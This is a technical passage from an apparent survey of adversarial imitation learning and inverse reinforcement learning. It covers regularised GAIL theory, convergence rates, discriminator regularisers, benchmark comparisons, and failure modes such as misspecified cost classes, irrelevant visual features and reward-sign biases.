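Zhou and colleagues penalise both the cost and the policy. With costs between −1 and 1 from a convex class R, their game is

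maximise over c, minimise over π: E_π[c] − E_π_E[c] + τ KL(π, π_ref) − (α/2) ( ω E_π_E[c²] + (1−ω) E_π[c²] ),

apart from a term that depends only on the expert. Each expectation is a sum over the T steps. KL(π, π_ref) is the expected total divergence of the learner's action probabilities from those of a fixed reference policy, and τ is its weight. The reference policy can be a cloned one. If it is uniformly random, this penalty is the familiar entropy term plus a constant.

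The squared penalty on the cost has strength α, and ω divides it between expert and learner data. Setting ω = ½ gives the penalty used in LS-IQ.

Each round starts with the policy, which, as in LS-IQ, has to minimise a corrected cost, here c − (α/2)(1−ω)c². The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode and fits Q by least squares to all the transitions collected so far, with targets recomputed for the current cost. It then lowers Q wherever the data leave it uncertain, so that the learner will explore there, and sets

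π(a|s) proportional to π_ref(a|s) exp(−Q(s,a)/τ).

The learner follows this policy for one episode, and the algorithm then updates the cost. It calculates a gradient from the new episode and all N demonstrations, and takes a step of mirror descent, a form of gradient descent in which the measure of distance can be chosen to suit the problem. Here the distance between two costs depends on how much they differ on the recorded pairs. The weight on this distance increases as data accumulate, so later steps change the cost less. After K rounds, the algorithm returns a random mixture of its policies and the average of its costs.

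For fixed α, ω and τ, the penalised gap is with high probability at most of order

T log|R| / N + [ T (d_R + log|R|) + T⁵ d_Q log|Q| / τ ] / K,

up to logarithmic factors, where d_R and d_Q are eluder dimensions of the classes of costs and value functions. The expert may act at random. However, the class of value functions must contain every function that the backward calculation can produce, which is a strong assumption.

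The error from the demonstrations does not depend on K, so increasing K cannot make up for a small dataset. The guarantee is also very loose, since the factor T⁵ is about 310 million at T = 50. Estimating the uncertainty in Q requires finding a maximum over all pairs of functions in the class, which is manageable for linear functions but not for typical neural networks. The algorithm is therefore more useful for showing which rates are possible than as a practical method.

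### How curvature cancels sampling noise

The faster rate comes from the curvature of the squared penalty. Consider a cost with a single entry c between −1 and 1. Let x be the true difference between the learner's and the expert's frequencies, and let x + e be the difference measured from the recordings. Without a penalty, the best c is 1 if the measured difference is positive and −1 if it is negative. If the error e flips the sign, the objective xc falls by 2|x|. A flip requires |e| to be at least |x|, so the loss can be as large as 2|e|.

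With the penalty (α/2)c², the chosen cost is (x + e)/α instead of x/α, provided both lie between −1 and 1. The objective xc − (α/2)c² is then e²/(2α) below its maximum. If α = 1 and e = 0.1, this shortfall is 0.005, while the shortfall without a penalty can reach 0.2. A hundred times as much data reduces e to 0.01, and the shortfall becomes 0.00005 with the penalty and up to 0.02 without it.

In the full proof, Zhou and colleagues cannot treat the cost as independent of the data, because the algorithm reuses the same demonstrations in every round and every cost after the initial one depends on them. The demonstrations' sampling errors therefore do not average out over rounds.

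They compare the current cost c_k with any rival cost c. Let v be the expert's average of (c_k − c)². The sampling error in this comparison is at most about √(vL/N), where L is a logarithm of the size of the class. For any a > 0,

√(vL/N) ≤ av + L/(4aN),

because the geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their average. The curvature of the penalty contributes −av to the same comparison, with a proportional to αω. The terms in v cancel and leave only L/(4aN). Costs that differ more are harder to compare on a finite sample, but the penalty's curvature grows with the difference at the same rate as the variance of the noise.

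The argument proves this inequality for all pairs of costs in a finite approximation of the class before applying it to the costs that the algorithm chose, so it does not require independence. This step uses half of the curvature. The other half limits how much the cost changes between rounds, so the cost player's regret grows with log K and the eluder dimension instead of √K.

The penalty on the policy has a similar effect. If the Q estimates in a state are too low by at most e, the policy's loss in that state is at most e²/(2τ) rather than proportional to e. This reduces the planning error from order 1/√K to order 1/K.

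### What the faster rate is worth

The theorem covers only the penalised gap. Zhou and colleagues state that it does not imply the same rate for the imitation gap, which must also account for the bias the penalties introduce.

A rough calculation shows how this bias affects the rate. It is an illustration and not a result from their paper. It considers only the estimation of the cost, with ω fixed and all constants and logarithms set to 1. Since costs lie between −1 and 1, the penalty can change the objective by an amount of order αT. For small α, the error from the demonstrations is of order T/(αN). The unpenalised gap is then at most about

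αT + T/(αN).

| Penalty strength α | Bound with N = 100 | Bound with N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 T | 1.00 T |
| 0.1 | 0.20 T | 0.10 T |
| 0.01 | 1.01 T | 0.02 T |

The best choice is α = 1/√N, which gives a bound of 2T/√N. Using 100 times as many demonstrations therefore reduces the bound by a factor of 10, just as it would without a penalty.

The estimate of the bias is pessimistic, but a more careful calculation gives the same rate. Suppose R also contains the zero cost, so that any cost in it can be scaled down. If some cost c gives the learner a total that is g higher than the expert's, the cost tc gives a difference of tg and incurs a penalty of at most t²αT/2. As long as g is no larger than αT, the best t leaves a penalised difference of at least g²/(2αT). If the theorem limits that difference to T/(αN), then

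g ≤ T √(2/N)

for every α. The theorem limits g² at the rate 1/N, which is the same as limiting g at the rate 1/√N.

The penalty on the policy has a similar trade-off. It pulls the learner towards the reference policy, which adds a bias proportional to τ, while the planning error is proportional to 1/(τK). The best τ is of order 1/√K, which makes the total error of order 1/√K as well.

### A fast rate from entropy alone

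In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour obtained a rate of 1/N for costs that are weighted sums of d features, with a positive entropy weight λ. They set a fixed limit on the feature weights but did not otherwise penalise the size of the cost. Their analysis assumes an exact solution to the min-max problem, so it does not involve K.

With linear costs, the recordings affect the IRL loss only through the average feature totals, so sampling error adds a linear function of the weights to the loss. A small error moves the minimising weights by a proportional amount, but the loss without sampling error rises only with the square of that movement. The sampling error is of order 1/√N, so the excess loss is of order 1/N.

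The objective gets its curvature from the entropy term, which makes the optimal policy respond smoothly to the weights. Without entropy, a small change in the weights could make the policy jump from one action to another. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the curvature changes little when the weights change slightly, and they assume that it is positive in every direction. If some changes in the weights never affect the policy, the same argument works for the remaining directions.

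With enough demonstrations, and leaving out logarithms and a smaller term in 1/N², their bound is

KL(expert, learner) ≤ constant × [ KL(expert, best policy in the class) + d*/(λN) ].

The "effective dimension" d* measures the variance of the expert's feature totals relative to the curvature of the loss. If the environment is deterministic and some allowed cost explains the expert, d* equals λd, and for large N the average divergence is about d/(2N). With 22 features, as in the taxi model, about 110 demonstrations would reduce the average divergence to 0.1.

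By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is 0.1, the learner's and the expert's probabilities for the same event may still differ by up to √(0.1/2), or about 0.22. Reducing this limit to 0.1 requires a divergence of 0.02, and therefore about 550 demonstrations.

The bound still holds under misspecification, when no allowed cost explains the expert. More data then bring the learner closer to the best policy in the class, but do not reduce the expert's divergence from that policy. If the actions are continuous and the expert is deterministic, that divergence is infinite and the bound gives no information, because entropy-regularised policies spread their probability over many actions.

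A lower bound shows that the rate for estimating the weights is the best possible in a deterministic environment. Even if we know the expert's weights approximately, every estimator has, for some weights in that neighbourhood, at least a 50% chance of a squared error of order λd/N, measured relative to the curvature. The constant in the proof is only about 0.00014, so the result establishes the rate but not a useful minimum number of demonstrations. If transitions are random, d* may exceed λd, and the upper and lower bounds no longer match. A likelihood-based method might close this gap, but its objective is generally not convex when transitions are random, and it is not known whether any efficient algorithm achieves the best rate.

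Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a separate bound on the imitation gap. If the true reward belongs to the reward class, the gap is at most the entropy weight λ times the range of possible entropies, plus twice the largest error in estimating the expert's return. That error shrinks like 1/√N. Entropy regularisation only adds to this bound, so λ should be zero or of order 1/√N.

The bound also points to a possible advantage of IRL over cloning. The paper cites 2025 work on cases in which offline methods that learn smooth policies without knowing the environment, as cloning usually does, have errors that grow exponentially with the horizon. An IRL method that knows the environment avoids this growth if the true reward is in its reward class and it can estimate the expert's returns accurately.

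### Where the gains come from

The table compares the main guarantees for a target error of ε. Its last column gives the class whose size determines how many demonstrations are needed.

| Method | Error | Demonstrations | Episodes | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, deterministic expert | Imitation gap | 1/ε | None | Policies |
| Cloning, random expert | Imitation gap | 1/ε² | None | Policies |
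| OPT-AIL and MB-AIL | Worst imitation gap in the class | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | Rewards |
| IRL with entropy and linear costs | Excess Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1/ε | None; environment known | Features |
| Squared penalty on the cost, KL penalty on the policy | Penalised gap | 1/ε | 1/ε | Costs |

In the last row, the squared penalty on the cost reduces the number of demonstrations to 1/ε and removes the cost player's √K regret, while the penalty on the policy makes planning faster. In the row above, all the curvature comes from entropy. The faster rate doesn't extend to the imitation gap in either case, because the lower bounds by Foster and colleagues still apply there. A penalty could improve the constants, but none of these theorems shows that it does.

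By contrast, a small class of costs R reduces the number of demonstrations needed to make the imitation gap itself small. When the expert's policy is stochastic, this number depends on log|R| instead of the log|Π| of behavioural cloning, where Π is the class of policies.

Even with the squared penalty, the class of costs must be small for the bound to be useful. In the earlier choice among 1,000 equally likely actions, suppose all 50 demonstrations are different. If the class allows every cost between −1 and 1, approximating it to within 1/N², as the proof requires, takes 2,500 values per action. Then log|R| is about 7,800, so the bound's log|R|/N term is about 156, although the gap cannot exceed 2.

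A sharper proof would do little to change this. The divergence corresponding to LS-IQ's penalty is at most 1, and it is 0.90 between the expert's own policy and these recordings. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a squared penalty limits the size of the cost but need not make the cost similar for similar states and actions.

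## What do experiments show about regularising the discriminator?

Most people regularise GAIL's discriminator with methods that make the cost similar for similar states and actions. Zhou and colleagues say this is commonly done to reduce overfitting to a finite set of demonstrations and to keep the learning signal useful for the policy. A regulariser that reduces overfitting should help most when demonstrations are few, and it should bring the learner closer to expert behaviour that the demonstrations don't include. A regulariser that only steadies training may help just as much when data are plentiful. Most experiments measure the learner's return, which can rise for either reason.

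### Which regularisers the convex theory covers

Ho and Ermon's theorem requires a penalty that is convex in the cost and does not depend on the learner's policy. The table sorts common regularisers by whether they are convex in the cost.

| Regulariser | Convex in the cost? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz limit | Yes | The average of two costs is never steeper than the steeper one |
| Gradient penalty with target 0, ‖∇c‖² | Yes | Gradients average linearly, and squared length is convex |
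| One-sided gradient penalty, max(0, ‖∇c‖ − 1)² | Yes | Only slopes above the limit count |
| Gradient penalty with target 1, (‖∇c‖ − 1)² | No | The average of two steep costs can be flat |
| Weight decay | Not in general | The cost depends on products of the weights |
| Spectral normalisation | No | A fixed network cannot represent every average of its possible outputs |
| Dropout | Does not apply | It adds noise to training and defines no penalty on the cost |
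| Mixup | Does not apply | It changes the classifier's training data |
| Entropy bonus for the discriminator | Only where D is above about 0.22 | The term is convex in D, but the cost is log D |
| Positive-unlabelled loss, without clipping | Yes | It changes the weights of the two terms in GAIL's own penalty |

The widely used gradient penalty with target 1, which comes from work on GANs, is not convex. If one cost rises with slope 1 everywhere and another falls with slope 1, both have a penalty of zero, but their average is flat and has a penalty of 1. The one-sided version is convex because it penalises only slopes steeper than 1. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2022), in *Lipschitzness is all you need to tame off-policy generative adversarial imitation learning*, tried both versions and found that they performed similarly in their experiments.

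Even a convex gradient penalty usually fails the second condition. The standard implementation measures the gradient at random points on the lines between expert pairs and learner pairs, and these points move as the policy changes. As with LS-IQ, the learner would then need a corrected cost to reach the saddle point. Measuring the gradient only at the expert's pairs avoids this problem.

Some programs do not penalise the gradient of GAIL's cost, log D. Orsini and colleagues penalise the gradient of the logit, z = log D − log(1 − D), and this penalty is not convex in the cost. Suppose that at one point one discriminator has D = 0.8 and a logit slope of 1, and another has D = 0.95 and a slope of 0. With target 0, their penalties are 1 and 0. Averaging the two costs gives D = 0.87 and a penalty of 0.61, above the 0.5 that convexity allows. This does little harm in theory, because GAIL's classification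 objective is concave in z as well as in the cost. The minimax theorem therefore still applies if we treat the logit as the variable, provided the points at which we measure the gradient stay fixed.

Weight decay shrinks the network's weights. As a penalty on the cost function, it is convex if the cost is a weighted sum of fixed features, but generally not if the cost is a deeper network, as in the earlier example with three multiplied weights. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, so no layer can stretch distances. With the usual activation functions, the whole network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The set of all such functions is convex, but the subset a given network can represent is not. For example, a network with one hidden rectified linear unit can produce max(0, x) or max(0, −x), but not their average, |x|/2.

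Dropout switches off random units during training. Mixup trains the discriminator on blends of expert and learner pairs, with labels blended in the same proportion. Both tend to make the discriminator smoother, but neither adds a fixed function ψ of the cost.

The positive-unlabelled loss, used in a method called PUGAIL, assumes that a fraction η of the learner's data already looks like the expert's. Without clipping and with GAIL's cost, it corresponds to the penalty

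ψ(c) = −Σ ρ_E(s,a) [ (1 − η) c(s,a) + η log(1 − e^c(s,a)) ].

This is convex, and with η = 1 it is GAIL's penalty without its linear term. For a pair that the learner and the expert visit equally often, the best D is 1 − η. With η = 0.7, the value that worked well on most of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, a matched pair has a cost of −1.20 and an unrecorded pair still has a cost of 0. That difference of 1.20 compares with 0.69 under GAIL's penalty. In the ideal game, this loss therefore discourages unrecorded behaviour more strongly than GAIL does, although people use it to stop the discriminator from overfitting. So it is hard to predict from convexity alone whether a regulariser will help.

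### Seven regularisers on ten tasks

Orsini and colleagues ran the largest comparison. Their ten tasks include the five locomotion tasks that Ho and Ermon used and three tasks for the simulated hand: turning a pen, opening a door and hammering a nail. The door and hammer tasks count twice, once with demonstrations from a program and once with human ones. They used 11 demonstrations per task and kept every twentieth state-action pair.

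Their first experiment varied 57 settings at random and trained more than 120,000 agents. They then removed the clearly poor options and trained over 250,000 more agents, from which they drew most of their conclusions. They evaluated each agent ten times during training, averaged the returns and rescaled them so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. For each regulariser, they reported the 95th percentile over all the random combinations of other settings. This is roughly the best score from 13 random attempts, which is what someone could expect after a modest amount of tuning.

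Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers: gradient penalty, spectral normalisation, mixup, dropout, weight decay, the positive-unlabelled loss and the entropy bonus. Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalty, dropout and weight decay did about equally well, only slightly behind it. The results for dropout and weight decay surprised the researchers, who had not seen either used in adversarial imitation before. The order did not change when they chose the best strength for each regulariser.

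The best regularisation strengths were far from those usual in supervised learning. The best dropout removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units, and the best weight decay coefficient was 10, much larger than normal. For the gradient penalty, a target of 1 was slightly better on most tasks, but the convex version, with a target of 0, was significantly better on hammering with human demonstrations.

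In a second test, they fixed most settings at their best values and, for each regulariser, retuned only the discriminator's learning rate and the observation scaling. With 30 training runs per setting, regularisation brought little or no improvement on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant. It helped on Humanoid and the hand tasks, where several regularisers usually did about equally well. The positive-unlabelled loss beat spectral normalisation on the two tasks with human demonstrations.

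The learning rate explains part of the gap between methods. A rate of 10⁻⁶ worked best for the unregularised discriminator, the entropy bonus and the positive-unlabelled loss, while 3 × 10⁻⁵ worked best for the other regularisers. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by at most roughly the learning rate in one step. At 10⁻⁶, it needs about 100,000 steps to move a weight by 0.1, so the network may stay close to its smooth starting point for much of the training. Researchers who use one learning rate for every method could easily blame the lack of a regulariser for poor results caused by a badly chosen rate.

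Regularisation helped more with human demonstrations than with program-generated ones. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator can overfit more easily to human quirks, such as pausing to think before acting. This is plausible, but their scores do not test it directly. The best 1% of configurations finished training with at least 2.3 times the human score on the door task and 3.0 times on the hammer task. The human demonstrators could stop before the door was fully open, and some of their hammer demonstrations appear to have failed. A learner can therefore score higher on these tasks by imitating the demonstrators less closely.

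Another result is a stronger hint of overfitting. Some algorithms also train the policy on the expert's recorded actions, with rewards from the discriminator. On Humanoid, adding even one expert transition for every 256 of the learner's significantly reduced performance. Orsini and colleagues suggest that such replay may not help because the discriminator overfits to the demonstrations and gives them rewards that are too high. However, they did not compare the discriminator's output on these demonstrations with its output on new ones. They also used 11 demonstrations throughout, so their results cannot show whether regularisers matter less with more demonstrations.

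### Is a smooth reward necessary?

Blondé and colleagues make a stronger claim about off-policy learning, in which the learner reuses old experience and so needs fewer new interactions. They argue that adversarial imitation works in this setting only if the reward is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it does not change too steeply around the points where the algorithm enforces this limit.

They describe a chain of errors that starts when the discriminator overfits and the reward forms narrow peaks at the recorded pairs. Off-policy methods estimate an action's value partly from their own estimates for the next state, so a peak in the reward can become a peak in the estimated value. A deterministic policy may then settle on that peak. Summing rewards over a whole trajectory dilutes the effect of any single peak, which is one reason to expect less of this problem when training uses only fresh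 trajectories.

They support this with a theorem about how steep the value function can be. Let δ be the largest slope of the reward. Let A limit how strongly the next state responds to the current state and action, and let B limit how strongly the policy's action responds to the state. For deterministic transitions and policies with no fixed end, they state that the slope of the value is at most

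δ / √(1 − γ²C), with C = A² max(1, B²),

whenever γ²C < 1. This bound is too small, because the proof assumes that the squared length of a sum never exceeds the sum of the squared lengths. Suppose that the state never changes, the policy always takes the same action and the reward is δ times the state. Then C = 1. Raising the state by one unit raises every future reward by δ, and therefore the value by δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 100δ, while the formula allows only about 7δ.

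A corrected bound is δ/(1 − γM), with M = A√(1 + B²), when γM < 1. The main conclusion still holds, because a smoother reward gives a smoother value function as long as the environment and the policy do not amplify small differences too much. However, the theorem is about the true value function, and a neural network's estimate can be steeper.

Blondé and colleagues tested discriminator regularisers on six control tasks with up to ten demonstrations, each reduced to about 50 state-action pairs. They ran each method five times for 12 or 48 hours. Without a gradient penalty, the learner collected almost no reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly, and combining it with noise on the expert labels helped considerably, but the learner still performed far worse than the expert. With a gradient penalty, the learner performed nearly as well as the expert, and adding further regularisers made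 little difference. The effect of the penalty was small only on the easiest task, balancing a double pendulum.

With fresh data, however, their learner reached top performance without any gradient penalty. It got there sooner without one on Ant and HalfCheetah, while the penalty sped up learning on Hopper and Walker and gave the best result on Humanoid. If the main problem were that the demonstrations are too few to define the expert's behaviour, we would expect the learner to fail here too. The contrast suggests that the penalty mostly helps keep the value estimates stable while the algorithm reuses old data.

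In response to a 2020 version of Blondé and colleagues' work, Orsini and colleagues trained off-policy agents on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant with excellent results and no explicit regulariser. They attribute the disagreement to tuning, because Blondé and colleagues used a single configuration while Orsini and colleagues searched over many. For example, the positive-unlabelled loss never produced an expert-like policy in Blondé and colleagues' experiments, but it was the best choice for Orsini and colleagues' human demonstrations, and they found that it works much better with a very low learning rate.

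In the 2022 version, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout, weight decay and mixup also encourage smoothness indirectly. Dropout at rate r, for instance, multiplies each layer's Lipschitz constant by 1 − r. Indirect smoothing explains why those methods can match a gradient penalty, but not why training with no regulariser also gives good results. A low learning rate might keep the reward smooth too, but neither study measured this. An explicit smoothness penalty is therefore not necessary in general, although it may be the easiest solution when there is no time to tune the discriminator. Both studies found that regularisation helps on Humanoid.

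### A penalty against oscillation

In GAIL, the discriminator and the policy keep reacting to each other, and the learner's return can swing up and down instead of settling. Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *C-GAIL*, address this with ideas from control theory. They add the penalty

(k/2) (D − ½)²

to the discriminator's loss on both expert and learner data. It is smallest when the discriminator cannot tell the two apart.

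They show that if the entropy weight λ is positive, GAIL cannot converge to an exact copy of the expert, even with unlimited data. This part of their analysis restates a property of the saddle point. GAIL still has a solution, but the entropy term moves it away from the expert, as it did for the cleaning robot.

A simplified model shows how the penalty reduces oscillation. Consider a single decision without entropy, and an action that the expert takes with probability E. Let x be the difference between D and ½, and y the difference between the learner's probability and E. Leaving aside the requirement that probabilities sum to 1, small differences change over training time according to

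dx/dt = −(8E + k) x + 2y,  dy/dt = −2x.

If E = 0.5, the differences die out without oscillating, even when k = 0. If E = 0.01, they oscillate, and each swing is 88% as large as the one before when k = 0, but only 17% as large when k = 1. The penalty therefore matters most for the expert's rare actions, for which the game has little damping without it.

The penalty is zero at D = ½, so it does not change the target. If λ is zero and some policy can match the recordings exactly, copying them is still a solution. An unrecorded pair that the learner visits still has D = 1 for any k up to 2. At k = 10, the largest value Luo and colleagues tried, D falls to 0.65, and the extra cost of such a pair over a matched one falls from 0.69 to 0.27. A strong penalty therefore discourages unrecorded actions less, which helps only if something else, such as entropy, gives the learner a reason to take them.

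Luo and colleagues prove stability only for a one-step problem, and only if a second correction acts on the policy. That correction requires the expert's true action probabilities, which a learner doesn't have. Their practical algorithm leaves it out and has no stability guarantee, even for the one-step problem.

The penalty works well in experiments. It was added to DAC, an off-policy version of GAIL, and tested on five control tasks with four demonstrations and five runs each. With the penalty, DAC reached its final performance about five times sooner on Hopper and twice as soon on HalfCheetah. The swings in its return shrank by a factor of more than three on Walker and about ten on Ant. In a separate test with the original GAIL, the penalty raised the average return on Ant from 2,087 to 2,411, against 2,408 for the expert, and cut the standard deviation from 187 to 21.

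They also measured the Wasserstein distance between the states the learner visits and those the expert visits, using 100 new expert trajectories so that the comparison was not limited to the training demonstrations. By the end of training, the penalty had more than halved this distance on all five tasks. The learner evidently imitated the expert better with the penalty, but this does not show that it had overfitted without it, since a policy that oscillates is also far from the expert. The faster convergence appeared with every dataset size from 4 to 18 demonstrations, which is consistent with a benefit from steadier training.

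### How rankings change with the task and the reward

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* contains a more recent comparison, in which spectral normalisation finished last for GAIL. Its main subject is the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. The researchers had a language model propose and combine about 200 such formulas, and kept those that brought the learner closest to the demonstrations in Wasserstein distance. With x for the logarithm of ρ_E/ρ_π, the best formula was

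r(x) = ½ sigmoid(x) (tanh(x) + 1).

This reward always lies between 0 and 1. If the learner visits a state-action pair about 7.4 times as often as the expert (x = −2), the reward is about 1% of its value for a pair they visit equally often, whereas GAIL's reward is still 18% of its corresponding value. The researchers argue that GAIL therefore keeps rewarding almost random behaviour, which makes the learning signal noisy. They call the method with the new reward DAIL.

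They then trained both methods under five regularisation settings on three simplified Atari games, using ten demonstrations and 16 runs. The table gives average scores, on a scale where the expert scores 1.

| Discriminator regulariser | GAIL, Asterix | GAIL, Breakout | GAIL, Space Invaders | GAIL, all three | DAIL, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
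| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL had its highest average score with no regulariser, but the results varied widely between games. A gradient penalty improved its score on Breakout and Space Invaders but more than halved it on Asterix. DAIL won in three of the five settings. The researchers had searched for its formula on Space Invaders, but it still wins in the same three settings if we exclude that game.

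Several factors could explain why these results conflict with Orsini and colleagues' ranking. The games have a few discrete actions instead of continuous torques, and the policy trained only on fresh data, a setting in which Blondé and colleagues also found regularisation less important. The regularisers' settings came from Orsini and colleagues, who had tuned them for continuous control, so spectral normalisation might have done better here with a different learning rate or a looser limit on the discriminator's slope.

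DAIL's good scores are also weak evidence about overfitting. The search favoured formulas whose learners ended up close to their training demonstrations, so a learner that memorised those demonstrations would score well. DAIL's formula does not correspond to an f-divergence, so the theory does not specify a target for it to converge to.

Some projects choose regularisers without such comparisons, or combine several. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports, without a rigorous test, that spectral normalisation seemed to improve stability and performance, and that penalising large weights seemed to help on a real robot. *Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines spectral normalisation, dropout, softened labels and a loss that stops updating the discriminator once it separates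 the two sources clearly enough. Readers can't tell from the final result of such a combination which part helped or why.

*DecompGAIL* (2025), which trains simulated road users to behave like real ones, provides a rare test of discriminator regularisation on separate validation data. It added gradient penalties to an ordinary multi-agent version of GAIL and to its own method, which separates the kinds of interaction that the discriminator judges. The penalties made the ordinary version modestly more realistic, mainly by reducing the variance of the discriminator's scores. But the discriminator still reacted to irrelevant details, such as how two neighbouring cars behaved towards each other, and the ordinary version remained much less realistic than the new method.

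With the new method, the same penalties slightly improved speeds and accelerations but made the traffic less realistic overall. The researchers explain that whether a car collides or leaves the road depends on sharp boundaries. A car that just touches another is in almost the same position as one that just misses it, but a good cost function has to assign them very different costs.

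## When does a penalty on the reward fail?

The traffic experiment shows how a penalty can do harm by ruling out the costs that explain the expert's behaviour. Suppose a cost may change by at most 1 per metre. Two positions 2 cm apart, one on the road and one just off it, can then differ in cost by at most 0.02. A difference of 100 would need a limit of 5,000 per metre, which is too loose to smooth the cost elsewhere on the road.

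### When the right cost is not allowed

The cleaning robot gives an exact example of such a failure. Suppose the cost may depend on the room but not on the action. An action then matters only through the room the robot will be in next, so under the optimal policy the probability of being in the kitchen at the next step is the same from either room. The expert's probabilities are 5/8 from the kitchen and 1/2 from the hall, so its policy is not optimal for any cost of this kind.

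Even with the expert's exact occupancy measure, IRL now produces a learner that goes to or stays in the kitchen with probability 0.6, whichever room it is in. This learner spends as much time in each room as the expert does, so ψ* is zero, but it leaves the hall 60% of the time instead of the expert's 50%. Without the entropy term, other policies do equally well, including one that leaves the kitchen half the time and the hall every time. If the true cost is 1 per switch, the expected cost is 0.8 for the expert and 1.2 for this last policy.

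More data can't correct this error. A penalty such as (α/2) Σ c² is less restrictive because it discourages large costs without forbidding them, and its effect fades if α shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. If α is fixed, the bias remains. In the choice among three actions, with an expert that always takes the first, raising α from 0.2 to 1 lowers the learner's probability of that action from 0.76 to 0.51, however many demonstrations there are.

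Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how imitation changes when the reward can depend only on the state. With 50 demonstrations of HalfCheetah, this restriction lowered their learner's average return from 1,840 to 892, while the expert scored 1,811. The drop was much smaller on their other three tasks.

The mismatch cannot reveal this failure, because training measures it only with the allowed costs. Many guarantees rely on assumptions that rule the failure out. For example, *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the true reward belongs to the discriminator's class. In practice, someone has to compare the learner with new expert recordings, using a measure that training did not use. If the learner and the expert differ on that measure,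 the remedy is a larger class of costs, which needs more demonstrations.

### Irrelevant features

A discriminator can also fail because its class of costs is too broad. If the expert's recordings differ from the learner's in a detail irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting, the discriminator can use it to tell them apart. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the problem grows as the learner improves, because its behaviour becomes harder to distinguish from the expert's while the irrelevant detail remains as informative as before.

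Under GAIL's penalty, a state-action pair that the expert and the learner visit equally often has a cost of −0.69, and a pair that the expert visits ten times as often as the learner has a cost of −2.40. If the background of every image multiplies the odds that it came from the learner by 1,000, the two costs become −0.001 and −0.010. The difference that should guide the policy shrinks by a factor of 190, and the learner cannot change the background.

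Żołna and colleagues tested this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. GAIL could learn this when the researchers restarted each episode once the arm began to behave like the expert, so that successful behaviour stayed rare in the learner's data. When they added two extra blocks to the table, this version of GAIL mostly failed because its discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each demonstration.

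Two further tests support that diagnosis. GAIL did much better when the learner's training episodes began with block positions copied from the demonstrations. The second test is one of the few experiments on adversarial imitation to show overfitting so directly. Żołna and colleagues recorded 25 extra demonstrations and kept them out of training. The discriminator gave the training demonstrations a probability close to 1 of coming from the expert, but classified the new ones as the learner's.

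Spectral normalisation helped only slightly and still failed with the extra blocks. Żołna and colleagues argue that a general limit on the discriminator cannot solve this problem, because the discriminator must detect where the red block is and can detect the other blocks in the same way. A strong limit may even make the problem worse if the irrelevant feature is easier to detect. Using fixed random image features made the shortcut harder for the discriminator to exploit, but was still less successful than their own method, TRAIL.

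TRAIL trains the discriminator to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the task. It collects the first ten frames of expert and learner episodes. Neither has begun the task by then, so any difference between the two sets should be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's training objective on them, which makes it unlearn the difference. Frames from a random policy, recorded in both settings, worked about as well.

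The next table gives the best average reward, out of a maximum of 200, in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods normally trained on images with random changes in colour, cropping and rotation.

| Task | Method | Distorted images | Original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the block | GAIL with early restarts | 165 | 115 |
| Lift the block | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | GAIL with early restarts | 30 | 5 |
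| Lift it with two extra blocks present | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks, TRAIL needed the distortions as well. TRAIL's constraint encodes the knowledge that the early frames are uninformative, and the distortions encode the knowledge that colour and small rotations don't matter. Ho and Ermon's framework can include such knowledge about the task. Requiring a cost to have the same average on two fixed sets of images is a linear constraint, so the allowed costs form a convex class. The theorem doesn't cover TRAIL itself, because some of its frames come from the current learner and its constraint switches on and off with the discriminator's accuracy.

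Later work found the same weakness with moving backgrounds. In *SeMAIL* (2023), the expert and the learner controlled the same simulated running cheetah in front of different videos. An earlier method, V-MAIL, kept the background in its model of the scene, and its learner received almost no useful reward. SeMAIL separates the cheetah's body from the background and shows the discriminator only the body. The discriminator's output then stayed close to ½. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) instead adapts a technique from supervised learning that aims to discard features with a spurious link to the label, and reports consistent improvements in both test settings.

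### The sign of the reward

GAIL's penalty allows only negative costs, so every reward −log D is positive. In Ho and Ermon's theory this is harmless, because all occupancy measures have the same sum, so adding a constant to the reward changes every policy's return equally. But many simulated tasks end early, when a body falls over or an arm reaches its target, and most programs then count the remaining reward as zero. A learner with positive rewards can therefore collect more reward by making the episode last longer.

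*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, where the episode ends. A learner moves to the second state, returns to the first, and then makes the expert's two moves. With γ = 0.99, the best discriminator for this learner gives the following rewards.

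| Move | Reward | Contribution to the expert's return | Contribution to the looping learner's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state to second | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Second state to first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second state to goal | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Total | | 1.11 | 1.49 |

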